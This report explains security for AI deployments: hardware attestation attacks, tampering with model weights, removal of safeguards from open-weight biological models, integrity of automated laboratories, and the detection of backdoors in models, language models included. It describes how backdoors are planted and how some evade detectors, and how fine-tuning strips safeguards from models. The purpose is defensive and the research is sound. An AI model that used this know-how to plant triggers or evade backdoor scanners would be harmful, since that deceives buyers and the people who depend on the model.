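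With that key they could sign an attestation for any software on any machine. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own and passed the check while running programs with no protection. A dishonest operator could use this method to send the hospital a valid attestation for version 4 of the X-ray model while running something else. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the physical attack takes three minutes.

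Chuang and colleagues trace the weakness to a design change. When manufacturers moved these environments from personal computers to servers, they wanted to increase encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte, so they switched to deterministic encryption and dropped the checks that detect altered or outdated data.

DDRop exploits the missing check for outdated data. The interposer silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the processor later reads the old encrypted data and accepts it as current. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the interposer costs under $200 and that the attack is more limited on AMD's processors than on Intel's.

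Intel and AMD both responded to the physical attacks by saying their products are not designed to resist someone with physical access, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel believes an update cannot change the encryption on existing processors. The manufacturers are entitled to limit what they promise, but a customer who rents a protected server to avoid trusting its operator must still trust that operator not to attack the hardware.

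The Fabricked and Mior attacks need no interposer. AMD's design assumes that the cloud company may control the motherboard firmware, which helps set the routes by which data reach memory. In Fabricked, malicious firmware leaves these routes open to change and diverts the security processor's writes. The table of memory owners therefore never takes effect, but the security processor still reports success. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that the attack worked every time and that AMD released firmware updates.

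XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way to manipulate the same routing system. The attack sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. This device lets the start-up checks pass while the real protections remain unset. Researchers have broken this part of the design twice within months, so it may have further flaws. Hospitals should therefore check that an attestation comes from a processor with current firmware, although this would not have detected the stolen keys in TEE.fail, which came from fully updated machines.

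A weakness in the connection can also undermine attestation, even if the hardware is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the method that ties an attestation to an encrypted connection. A customer could verify a genuine server and then unknowingly send data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages with AI, among others. In the hospital's case, a scan and its result could pass through a machine that nobody had checked.

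Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify where a server is, or accept attestation only from particular processors they know are in a secure building. A hospital with its own server in a locked room can do this fairly easily. An army has to assume that the enemy will sometimes capture a vehicle and have weeks to work on it. It should give each vehicle its own keys, so that one capture doesn't compromise the rest, and stop trusting those keys as soon as the vehicle goes missing.

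### Weights that stay in memory for weeks

Suppose the hospital's server verifies and loads the X-ray model on 1 June, then runs without a restart until mid-July. On 10 June, an intruder uses altered firmware or induced bit flips to change some of the model's weights in memory. The file on disk still matches its signature. Attestation also gives the same result as before, because R still holds only the measurements from 1 June. A trusted execution environment is meant to block such changes, but the attacks above show that it can fail.

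RAND recommends verifying weights regularly. To detect changes made after loading, the server has to hash the weights in memory rather than the file. Software often rearranges weights when it loads them, so the server needs to record new hashes immediately after a verified load and compare later hashes with them.

Checking the weights of a running model takes little computation. A language model with 7 billion weights, stored in two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. If the server divides this into 14,000 blocks of one megabyte and hashes one block a second, it checks the whole model in just under four hours. It would detect a lasting change to even a single bit within that time. A brief change could escape, because a change to one block that lasts ten minutes has only about a 4% chance (600/14,000) of being present when the server checks that block. The check also fails if altered firmware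 returns the old values to the checking program.

Restarting the server every night is a simple safeguard. It reloads the weights from the verified file, so most changes made in memory last no more than a day. It also repeats the measured start-up, which should expose altered firmware. A drone cannot restart during a mission, but its crew can restart it shortly before take-off.

### Updates, compression and fine-tuning

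A hash comparison can also fail when nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose an equipment maker compresses version 4 to fit on a portable X-ray machine by rounding each weight to the nearest hundredth. A weight of 0.4137 becomes 0.41, which the file can store as the whole number 41. The model's answers may hardly change, but its hash is completely different, and the hospital can't tell from the hash whether someone rounded the weights or replaced them.

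Chaudhuri and colleagues treat every compressed or fine-tuned model as a new product that needs its own build record. The equipment maker's record would contain the hash of the original weights, the compression program and its settings, and the hash of the compressed weights. The equipment maker signs this record and the new files. The hospital verifies both companies' signatures and checks that the hash of the original weights in the equipment maker's record matches the one on the supplier's signed list.

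This restores the chain, but the hospital now has to trust a second company. A dishonest equipment maker, or anyone who steals its key, could present a backdoored model as a compressed copy of version 4. The supplier or an independent laboratory can check the compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing the hashes, because the same program with the same settings can usually produce exactly the same file.

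Fine-tuning is harder to repeat exactly, because training involves random choices and small differences between processors can affect the result. So the hospital has to rely on the signed record and test the model again, as it must after any change to the weights.

A model's signature remains valid after a newer version comes out, so an intruder could reinstall the old version to bring back a known fault. To prevent this, the server can store the highest version number it has accepted and refuse anything lower. If version 4 turns out to be faulty, the supplier can release the version 3 weights again as version 5.

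Firmware and operating system updates also change R, even if the model stays the same. The hospital needs the new expected value before it installs an update, or its own maintenance will look like an attack. Staff who see such false alarms every month may start approving them without checking.

An organisation that fine-tunes a model on its own data creates a new model, so it needs its own signing keys and build records. A laboratory that updates a protein-design model every week would produce 52 signed versions a year. If it stores each protein design with the hash of the model version that produced it, it can later identify which designs came from a version it no longer trusts.

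## Biological models: keeping safeguards in place when the weights can be changed

A hospital checks the signature on its X-ray model because it wants to run the approved version, but someone who wants a biological model without its safeguards has no reason to check. If the developer has published the weights, that person can download them and run an altered copy on a private computer. The signature on the original stays valid, and access rules on the developer's server don't affect a copy that never contacts it.

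Safeguards should stop a model from helping someone make a dangerous organism or toxin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why open-weight models, which anyone can download, lose these safeguards easily. Users can switch off any separate filter on requests or answers and fine-tune the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. The developer cannot see this happening or recall the copies. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not withdraw a version of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, with over 3 million downloads a month.

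Developers usually publish the weights of specialised biological models, which are smaller than the leading language models and therefore easier to modify. Publication lets other laboratories check the results and adapt the model to their own proteins. Developers worried about misuse can leave hazardous data out of training, train the model to resist modification, or keep the weights on a server and vet the users.

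### Leaving hazardous text out of training

An attacker cannot recover a dangerous fact from a model that never learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained some models on the full text and others on filtered versions.

The filter flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list connected with hazardous biology, and these made up 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The strict version deleted all of them. In the milder version, a small language model read the flagged documents and kept those it scored as harmless. Building and running the whole filter took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

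The team measured the result with public questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The original questions were a poor test because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so the team dropped the ones that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the team scored each answer separately, so the model never saw the options side by side. Guessing would score about 25% on either test.

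| Filter in the main training stage | Filter in the final training stage | Hazard-related questions, options shown | Hazard-related questions, answers scored separately | General knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Milder | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Milder | Milder | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

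Filtering reduced the second score to roughly the level of guessing and left general ability almost unchanged. On the first test, the filtered models still scored 9 to 10 points above guessing, about half the unfiltered model's margin. Some of their remaining margin may come from skill at multiple-choice questions rather than knowledge of biology.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (each step is one update of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of hazard-related text. Safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone equipped to run 100 could probably run thousands. The 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the models' original training text. The team expects suitable training material to be harder to obtain than computing power.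 The hazard-related dataset and questions they used cost over $200,000 to create, even though the material is fairly harmless.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts given in the prompt. The filtered models did well on hazard-related questions when given a passage with the answer. This matters less than it seems, because anyone who has the passage can read it without the model.

Other developers have had less success. OpenAI reduced the amount of biology data in the training of gpt-oss and compared it with o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) concludes that the filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Casper and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on details that developers often don't publish, such as how much data they removed. They also find that filtering is better at removing knowledge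 of a whole scientific field than at preventing general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to obey harmful requests.

Legitimate researchers lose whatever the filter removes. At a more lenient setting, the two-stage filter of O'Brien and colleagues deleted only 0.94% of the main training documents, which means it rated nearly nine in ten of the flagged documents as more likely harmless than hazardous. The strict version deleted those as well. The loss would hardly affect scores on a general knowledge test, but a vaccine researcher might notice it.

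### Data exclusion in protein and genome models

Excluding sensitive training data is a less durable safeguard in biological models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained protein models of several sizes with and without a sensitive class of proteins. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving that class but nearly as good at the rest, and the difference grew with model size. In one kind of prediction, enlarging a filtered model brought 99% of the usual improvement on other proteins but only 36% on the excluded ones. But a modest amount of further training restored the lost ability.

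Filtering training data may protect language models partly because good training material is scarce, but much biological data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models, or to the data that would restore the missing ability. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that an open genome model probably still held some of the knowledge that data exclusion should have kept out.

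These studies measured how well models make certain predictions, and nobody yet knows how to estimate the risk of harm from such scores. The same predictions help people design vaccines, so exclusion takes a useful tool away from everyone who uses the published version. Maiwald and colleagues mention a possible compromise, in which training confines the sensitive knowledge to a small group of weights. The developer can then delete those weights from the public model and keep a complete version for trusted users.

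### Training a model to resist modification

A developer can instead let the model learn everything and then train it so that the hazardous knowledge is hard to use or recover. One method, circuit-breaking, acts on the lists of numbers that pass between the model's layers. For harmless text, training keeps each list h close to its original value. For hazardous text, training pushes the new list h′ towards

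h · h′ = 0

This means the new list is at right angles to the old one. If h was (3, 4), for example, h′ could be (−4, 3), because 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3 = 0. The later layers then no longer receive the information they need to produce the hazardous answer.

In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit-breaking worked about as well as filtering until the team retrained the models. It then failed quickly, even when the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. The same retraining had no effect on the filtered models. A laboratory that adapts a circuit-broken model to its own reports could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. Unlike filtering, circuit-breaking stopped models from using hazardous passages in the prompt. The two methods together resisted several attacks better than either alone, but no combination withstood every attack the team tried.

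Earlier claims for this approach have not held up well. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to survive rigorous attack. O'Brien and colleagues cite later tests in which the method resisted fine-tuning poorly, made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. The last two problems would affect legitimate users even if nobody attacked the model.

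*TamperBench* (2026) notes that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that even the best last only several hundred. Because each team had chosen its own attacks and measures, *TamperBench* offers a common test and applies nine attacks to 21 language models. The November update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still called technical protections for open-weight models immature. Casper and colleagues go further and say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. If they are right, training models to resist tampering can only make attacks harder.

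### Keeping the weights on a server with vetted access

The most reliable way to keep safeguards in place is not to publish the weights. Users instead send requests to the developer's server through an application programming interface (API) and receive predictions or designs. The developer can screen requests, cut off users who behave suspiciously, and protect the weights with the signatures and attestation that a hospital would use.

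*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes matching the checks on users to the risk of the tool. The lowest risk level includes models that predict whether two proteins will interact, and the highest includes models trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new experimental data.

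| Risk of the tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Users with a verified affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Users with a verified affiliation and a reason to use the tool | Users with a verified affiliation |
| 4. High | Users with a verified affiliation and a specific project that needs the tool | Users with a verified affiliation and a reason to use the tool |

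An institutional email address may be enough to verify an affiliation. At the higher levels, the provider might hold a video call, look for publications, or ask for grant documents.

Vetting costs money and can exclude legitimate users. Developers told Carter and Butchello about computing bills, legal fees and the staff time needed to check users. Criteria for legitimacy tend to favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly those outside rich countries. Some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear that revealing their research interests could cost them funding. Many journals also require authors to publish their models so that others can check the work. However, an API can open a model to biologists who don't have the computers or the programming skills to run it themselves.

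O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the disadvantage to approved users. A provider could leave hazardous knowledge out of the model and give only those users a reference database that contains it.

Managed access is already in use. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through a server but restricts the weights to non-commercial researchers. There is little evidence on how much misuse managed access prevents. Carter and Butchello based their framework on six case studies, interviews with 15 more people and a workshop. This evidence can show that the approach is practical, but not that it stops attackers. In early 2026, NTI was still planning a platform to demonstrate the approach. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, says it also plans tiered access to the data and tools on its own platform. The protection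 also depends on nobody leaking the weights. A licence can forbid approved users to share them, but once a copy is public, the model is as exposed as any other open-weight model.

### How a changed file could become a physical product

Even when the model and its safeguards are intact, someone can change the model's output before a laboratory uses it. Suppose a company wants a better enzyme for washing powder. A protein-design model returns a sequence of 300 amino acids. Software converts this into 900 nucleotides, the units of DNA, and the company orders the DNA from a supplier. A robot puts the DNA into bacteria, grows them and measures how well the enzyme works. The results help to train the next version of the model.

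A single changed amino acid can ruin an enzyme, and an intruder in a company's computers might alter the enzyme's sequence or a robot's instructions. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of the field, warns that attackers could manipulate DNA sequence data and that automated facilities might make harmful components without their operators knowing. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* lists DNA ordering platforms and laboratory information systems among the weak points.

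The table gives a check for each step. Each check needs a reference that the intruder cannot also change.

| Step | Possible change | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Design file | A different protein | Sign the file when the model produces it, and verify it before ordering |
| Translation into DNA | The wrong protein, or unwanted signals in the DNA | Translate back with separate software, and scan for known signals |
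| DNA order | A different or hazardous sequence | Hazard screening by the supplier; sequencing of the delivered DNA |
| Robot instructions | Wrong volumes, temperatures or order of steps | A separate program with fixed limits; approval by a named person |
| Results | False data for the next model | Control samples with known results; a protected log |

If an intruder changes the design before the company places its order, the supplier will make the altered DNA exactly as ordered. Comparing the delivery with the order will show no fault, so the company has to compare the delivery with the signed design. A bad design from a backdoored model would still pass that check, so the company also has to test the enzyme itself.

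Translation can also introduce a fault without an attacker. Several combinations of nucleotides encode the same amino acid, and software chooses the ones that suit the host organism. *Unintended Creation or Insertion of Antisense Promoter Motifs During Codon Optimization* points out that most of these programs do not check whether their choices create new control signals in the DNA. Translating the DNA back would still give the right protein, so a laboratory needs a separate scan for these signals.

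### Screening DNA orders

Many DNA suppliers check orders against lists of hazardous sequences. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes SecureDNA, a free automated service that screens orders of 30 nucleotides or more without exposing customers' designs. Its developers tested it on 67 million nucleotides that suppliers in the United States, Europe and China had made. A test on real orders can show how often the service wrongly flags harmless DNA, but it is weaker evidence of how well the service detects hazardous DNA, because real orders rarely contain it.

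Screening also would not alert the washing-powder company if an intruder had replaced a working enzyme with a useless one, since neither sequence is dangerous. To detect the swap, the company would have to sequence the delivered DNA. Reading all 900 nucleotides would normally reveal even one change.

Screening of DNA orders is uneven. *Screening State of Play* reported in 2024 that the US government's guidance was not binding and that suppliers regulated themselves through a voluntary consortium. *Substitution Attacks* also raises a concern about benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. An outside company may not see these orders, so the machine itself has to screen them and resist tampering.

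### Checks inside automated laboratories

Laboratory robots carry out whatever instructions they receive. *AEGIS* (2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, calls them "biologically blind" because they have no information about what an experiment is supposed to achieve. If a run fails unnoticed, the false results go into the next model update and influence later experiments, much like poisoned training data. *AEGIS* adds one check on the instructions before a run and another on the robot's physical actions during it. These checks are meant to catch mistakes, but they could also expose some deliberate changes if an intruder cannot alter the checking program too.

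People can check physical conditions that software cannot detect. In the chemistry laboratory that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes, an AI agent proposes the experiment, but a named technician must certify which chemicals and vials are in place. The system refuses requests that don't fit the robot's current state. *Safe-SDL* (2026) likewise recommends explicit authorisation steps and an audit trail. Both are harder to maintain in a cloud laboratory, where customers submit experiments over the internet. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) notes that a customer in one country may design an experiment that robots carry out in another, and it discusses identity checks and a security consortium for such laboratories.

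*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (2026) describes a system that adds entries to a log without overwriting old ones, but someone with administrator rights could still change the underlying records. The system therefore needs tamper-evident storage, for example using the linked hashes that protect training data. The design has not yet been fully tested.

*Automated Laboratory Security Tiers* (Smith, Hanke and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal. It would classify a laboratory by the most dangerous thing it could produce if an attacker took full control, rather than by the materials it normally handles. A laboratory that cannot make or modify DNA or living organisms would need no special biosecurity measures. The most capable laboratories would sequence all incoming and outgoing biological material, isolate their control systems from the internet and require two people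 for critical tasks. The paper also suggests recording every run on hardware that compromised control software cannot overwrite.

Current practice falls well short of this. The laboratory operators interviewed did not sequence the material that customers sent in, and none of the US federal rules surveyed required it. Screening instructions alone is not enough, because many steps in harmful work look like routine ones.

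The size of the danger is uncertain. Smith and colleagues interviewed 21 people, only five of them from automated laboratories. Most of the operators and biosecurity experts doubted that today's laboratories could produce a pathogen without extensive work by staff on site, who would probably notice. But nobody has formally tested what these laboratories could make under an attacker's control, or whether the proposed checks would stop it. Smith and colleagues recommend such tests, using low-risk organisms.

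## Examining a model for hidden backdoors

A signed build record can prove that a model arrived exactly as its supplier made it, but not that the supplier was honest or had clean data. A hospital buying an X-ray model, or an army buying a target-recognition model, normally receives the weights and perhaps a few sample images. Without the training data, the buyer cannot screen for poisoned examples, so it has to look for a backdoor in the finished model. It can compare the weights with those of other models, search for an input that acts as a trigger, or examine the numbers the model computes internally.

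Much of the evidence on these methods comes from the TrojAI programme. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, started TrojAI in 2020, and Reese and colleagues published the programme's final report in January 2026.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

TrojAI contracted research teams to write programs that examine a model and estimate the probability that it has a backdoor. To test these detectors, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its partners trained 19,264 models and put backdoors in about half of them. The models included image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors, agents that learn by trial and error, and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

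In each round, the teams received some models labelled as clean or backdoored and used them to develop a detector. NIST then ran the detector on hidden models, in a virtual machine with no network connection, and returned the scores. The teams never saw the hidden models, so they couldn't examine them by hand or adjust the detector midway. In later rounds NIST gave out fewer examples, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored model, because a real buyer may have little to compare with.

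A badly trained model can look like a backdoored one. If a model often mistakes tanks for lorries, a detector may report this ordinary error as a backdoor. The testers therefore tried to make their models accurate and resistant to deceptive inputs, but false alarms remained a major problem throughout the programme.

### Statistical analysis of the weights

Suppose a model sorts vehicles into ten classes, and a backdoor makes it call any vehicle a lorry when a certain pattern is on the roof. The model's last layer has one row of weights for each class. The "lorry" row has to respond to features of tanks, cars and buses as well as lorries, so it tends to accumulate unusually large positive weights. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, adds up each row and calculates

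Q = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / (largest sum − smallest sum)

If nine of the sums range from 2.1 to 2.5 and the "lorry" sum is 4.9, Q is 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86. With ten values, statisticians usually treat a value as an outlier if its Q is above about 0.47. The normal spread of the sums differs between model designs, so a tester should first set the threshold using models known to be clean or backdoored.

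Other detectors use many more statistics, including each layer's smallest, largest and average weight and its singular values, which describe how strongly a matrix of weights stretches the lists of numbers that pass through it. The tester collects clean and backdoored models of the same type, trains a small classifier to tell them apart by these statistics, and applies it to the suspect model. This needs no sample images and is usually fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute took between 9 and 50 minutes for most sets of test models, although one set of object detectors took 34 hours.

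The table gives ROC-AUC scores that the TrojAI teams reported. The linear classifier works directly on the model's weights, and the last column covers methods that search for the trigger or the output it causes.

| Models tested | Weight statistics | Linear classifier on weights | Search for trigger or output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detectors, earlier test | – | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors, later test | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
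| Question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Trial-and-error agents, first test | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Trial-and-error agents, second test | 0.95 | 0.89 | – |
| Malware detectors, first test | 0.99 | – | – |
| Malware detectors, third test | 0.72 | – | – |
| Large language models | – | – | 1.00 |

Weight analysis worked best on small models. A large model has more weights than its task needs, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes to the weights that look like normal variation.

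The order of the neurons causes another difficulty. If someone swaps two neurons in a layer together with their connections, the model gives the same answers, but its weights are in different places. A classifier that compares models position by position is then comparing unrelated weights. For networks that had started from different random weights, sorting the weights by size before the comparison raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 in a set that read handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 in a set that read road signs. For models built on a shared starting point, sorting removed useful information, and the ROC-AUC for one type of model fell from 1.00 to 0.80.

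Reese and colleagues found that detecting a backdoor was much easier when the tester had the clean model the supplier started from, because the tester could then examine only what fine-tuning had changed. A hospital therefore has another reason to ask for the build record, which identifies the starting model. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies this kind of comparison to language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the weights suggest that each is the trigger. When attackers tried to move the trigger's signal to other layers, a simple version of the method found the trigger in 8 of 12 cases, and an improved version ranked it first in all 12.

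Weight analysis normally gives only a probability that a model has a backdoor. A buyer who wants to reject a contract or accuse a supplier needs stronger evidence, such as a trigger that anyone can test.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion looks for an input change that forces the model to give a chosen output. Reese and colleagues considered it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew larger. To test the X-ray model, the program chooses an output, such as "no nodule", and describes a possible trigger by a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The altered version of image x is

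x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A pixel keeps its value where m is 0 and takes the pattern's value where m is 1. The program then searches for the m and p that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ′), t) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, t is the chosen output, and the loss L is high when the model gives an output other than t for image i. The first part averages this loss over n sample images. The second part penalises large changes, where ‖m‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

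The program starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and improves them step by step, as training does with weights, but the model's weights stay fixed. It repeats this search for every possible output.

The size penalty matters because a large enough change can force almost any output. Covering a tank with a picture of a lorry would make even a model without a backdoor classify the image as a lorry. If nine of a model's ten labels need masks of 80 to 120 pixels and the tenth needs only 9, the tenth is suspicious. An X-ray model with two labels gives little to compare, so the hospital would need to run the same search on similar models that it trusts.

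Repeating the search for every output takes a long time. One TrojAI method, K-Arm, starts with all the labels but soon searches mainly those whose masks are shrinking fastest. This cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with earlier programs. Object detectors were even harder to scan, because a picture can contain many objects in many positions. Existing scanners needed about 50 hours per model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A specialised program, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds and classified 94% of 594 models correctly, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

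Some backdoors need two triggers at once, such as a patch in a picture and a word in the question about it. Searching for either trigger alone reveals little. Another TrojAI method searches for both together, which raised the ROC-AUC on such models from 0.6 to 0.92.

Attackers can also design backdoors to evade these searches. The program can improve its guess step by step only if a partly correct trigger already shifts the model's output. One TrojAI team built a backdoor called GRASP that changes how the model responds to inputs close to the trigger, and searches of this kind missed it.

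### Detecting backdoors in language models

Words cannot be changed in small steps the way pixel brightness can, so trigger inversion for text starts with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and gradually concentrates the weight on a few of them. PICCOLO, a program that works this way, reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 in tests on 3,839 models, most of them text classifiers.

Large language models accept much longer inputs, and nobody can search all of them. BAIT, the program with the perfect score in the table, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If poisoned training has taught a model to produce a certain sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT appends each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same words every time. If the model does so with very high probability,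 BAIT flags it and reports the sentence.

BAIT averaged 0.98 on a wider set of models, while older search methods averaged 0.61. However, BAIT depends on the backdoor producing a fixed output, so it would have much less to find if a backdoor made a medical assistant recommend unsafe doses in varying words.

Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, has a similar weakness: it relies on the model having memorised its poisoned training text, so that some of the text appears when the model writes without a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

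*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of that assumption. The trigger was a topic, obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter, which could be worded in many ways. Only one of 512 unprompted texts was related to that topic.

Reese and colleagues write that the range of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models. That seems too strong for backdoors that produce a fixed output, which BAIT and Microsoft's scanner often find, but it is fair for backdoors that depend on a subject or the course of a conversation. The models in these tests were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose weights a buyer normally cannot inspect.

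### Linear probes on internal activations

A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a particular input. If h is the list of activations at one layer, the probe calculates

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(w · h + b)))

where p is the estimated probability that the backdoor is active. The tester finds the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on labelled examples, while the model itself stays unchanged.

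Probes work best on simple backdoors. In the TrojAI experiments, the best probes averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the target output directly followed the trigger and 0.865 when the output appeared at a random position. A model that must respond immediately probably has to represent the trigger clearly at that point, whereas if the response is delayed, the signal can be weaker and spread over many words.

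A buyer who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples for training a probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which researchers partly avoided this problem by training probes on general pairs of contrasting texts without the trigger. The probes still detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. But they react only when a triggered input arrives, so they are more useful for monitoring a system in use than for inspecting it before purchase.

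Other detectors examine attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each word influences the others. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, found that a trigger word draws attention to itself regardless of the surrounding text. Lyu also put a backdoor in a clinical language model and could activate it with short strings, such as "mn", in a patient's notes. A program could look for strings that attract attention this way, but someone could easily mistake "mn" for an abbreviation or a typing error.

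A TrojAI team studied agents that learn by trial and error, measuring how small changes in what an agent sees affect its choice of action. In a simulated world with pools of lava, clean agents showed a clear aversion to the lava and backdoored ones did not. A detector built on this difference scored 0.99, and 0.98 in new surroundings without adjustment. It did not need the trigger, which makes the approach attractive for military robots, but the simulation was much simpler than a battlefield.

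### Why high scores may not carry over

A detector can learn the quirks of the test models instead of the signs of a backdoor. In NIST's earlier test of object detectors, which used two model designs and one set of images, the linear classifier on weights scored 0.96. In the later test, which used more varied designs and images, it scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing.

The teams could also fit their detectors to the hidden models without seeing them, by submitting a new version roughly every 12 hours and keeping the changes that raised the score. NIST therefore held back a further set of models to measure how much of the improvement was real.

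Reese and colleagues tested four detectors that had perfect scores on the standard language-model test. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as chance. The standard test had only 12 hidden models, which is enough to make a perfect score unlikely to be luck but too few to represent many kinds of attack. An attacker might choose a weak backdoor because it may be harder to detect, and one that works on half of all attempts is still useful to someone who can try repeatedly.

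A buyer should therefore ask which kinds of model and backdoor the developer tested the detector on. A detector's score on road-sign classifiers is a poor guide to how well it will work on models that read chest X-rays. The TrojAI teams had to do considerable work to adapt a technique from images to text, even when the basic idea stayed the same.

### Natural backdoors in clean models

A model can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker. If most training pictures of cows show grass, the model may learn to recognise cows by the grass. If one hospital treats the sickest patients and its scanner prints a distinctive label on every X-ray, a model might learn to associate the label with disease. Trigger inversion could then find that a small change, adding the label, reliably alters the diagnosis.

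One TrojAI method, Ex-Ray, tries to separate these natural backdoors from planted ones. It identifies the neurons that normally distinguish two classes, such as cars and lorries, then checks which neurons the suspected trigger uses to turn one class into the other. If the two sets of neurons are largely the same, Ex-Ray classifies the trigger as a natural feature. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17% to 41%, depending on the test.

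An investigator who wants to know whether a supplier cheated needs to tell a planted backdoor from a natural one. The difference matters less to a patient, because an attacker who discovers a natural backdoor can use it just as well. A hospital that finds a small mark that reverses a model's diagnoses should refuse the model whatever the cause, and retrain it on more varied images or have the supplier do so.

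### Why most alarms are false when backdoors are rare

Suppose a public model site screens 100,000 models and one in 1,000 has a backdoor. The detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All models | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are correct, or about 2%. In a TrojAI test, where half the models had backdoors, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. The detector is equally good in both cases, but the public site has 999 clean models for every backdoored one.

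Nobody knows the true rate. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems, so one in 1,000 may be too high. If it is, an even smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

Running a second detector on the flagged models would help if its errors were unrelated to the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 backdoored models and 250 clean ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be correct. The gain is probably smaller in practice, since a natural backdoor can cause false alarms in both detectors.

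A recovered trigger is better evidence, because the hospital can put it on a few hundred new X-rays and count how many diagnoses change. If many change, this proves that the model is unsafe, though not that someone planted the trigger.

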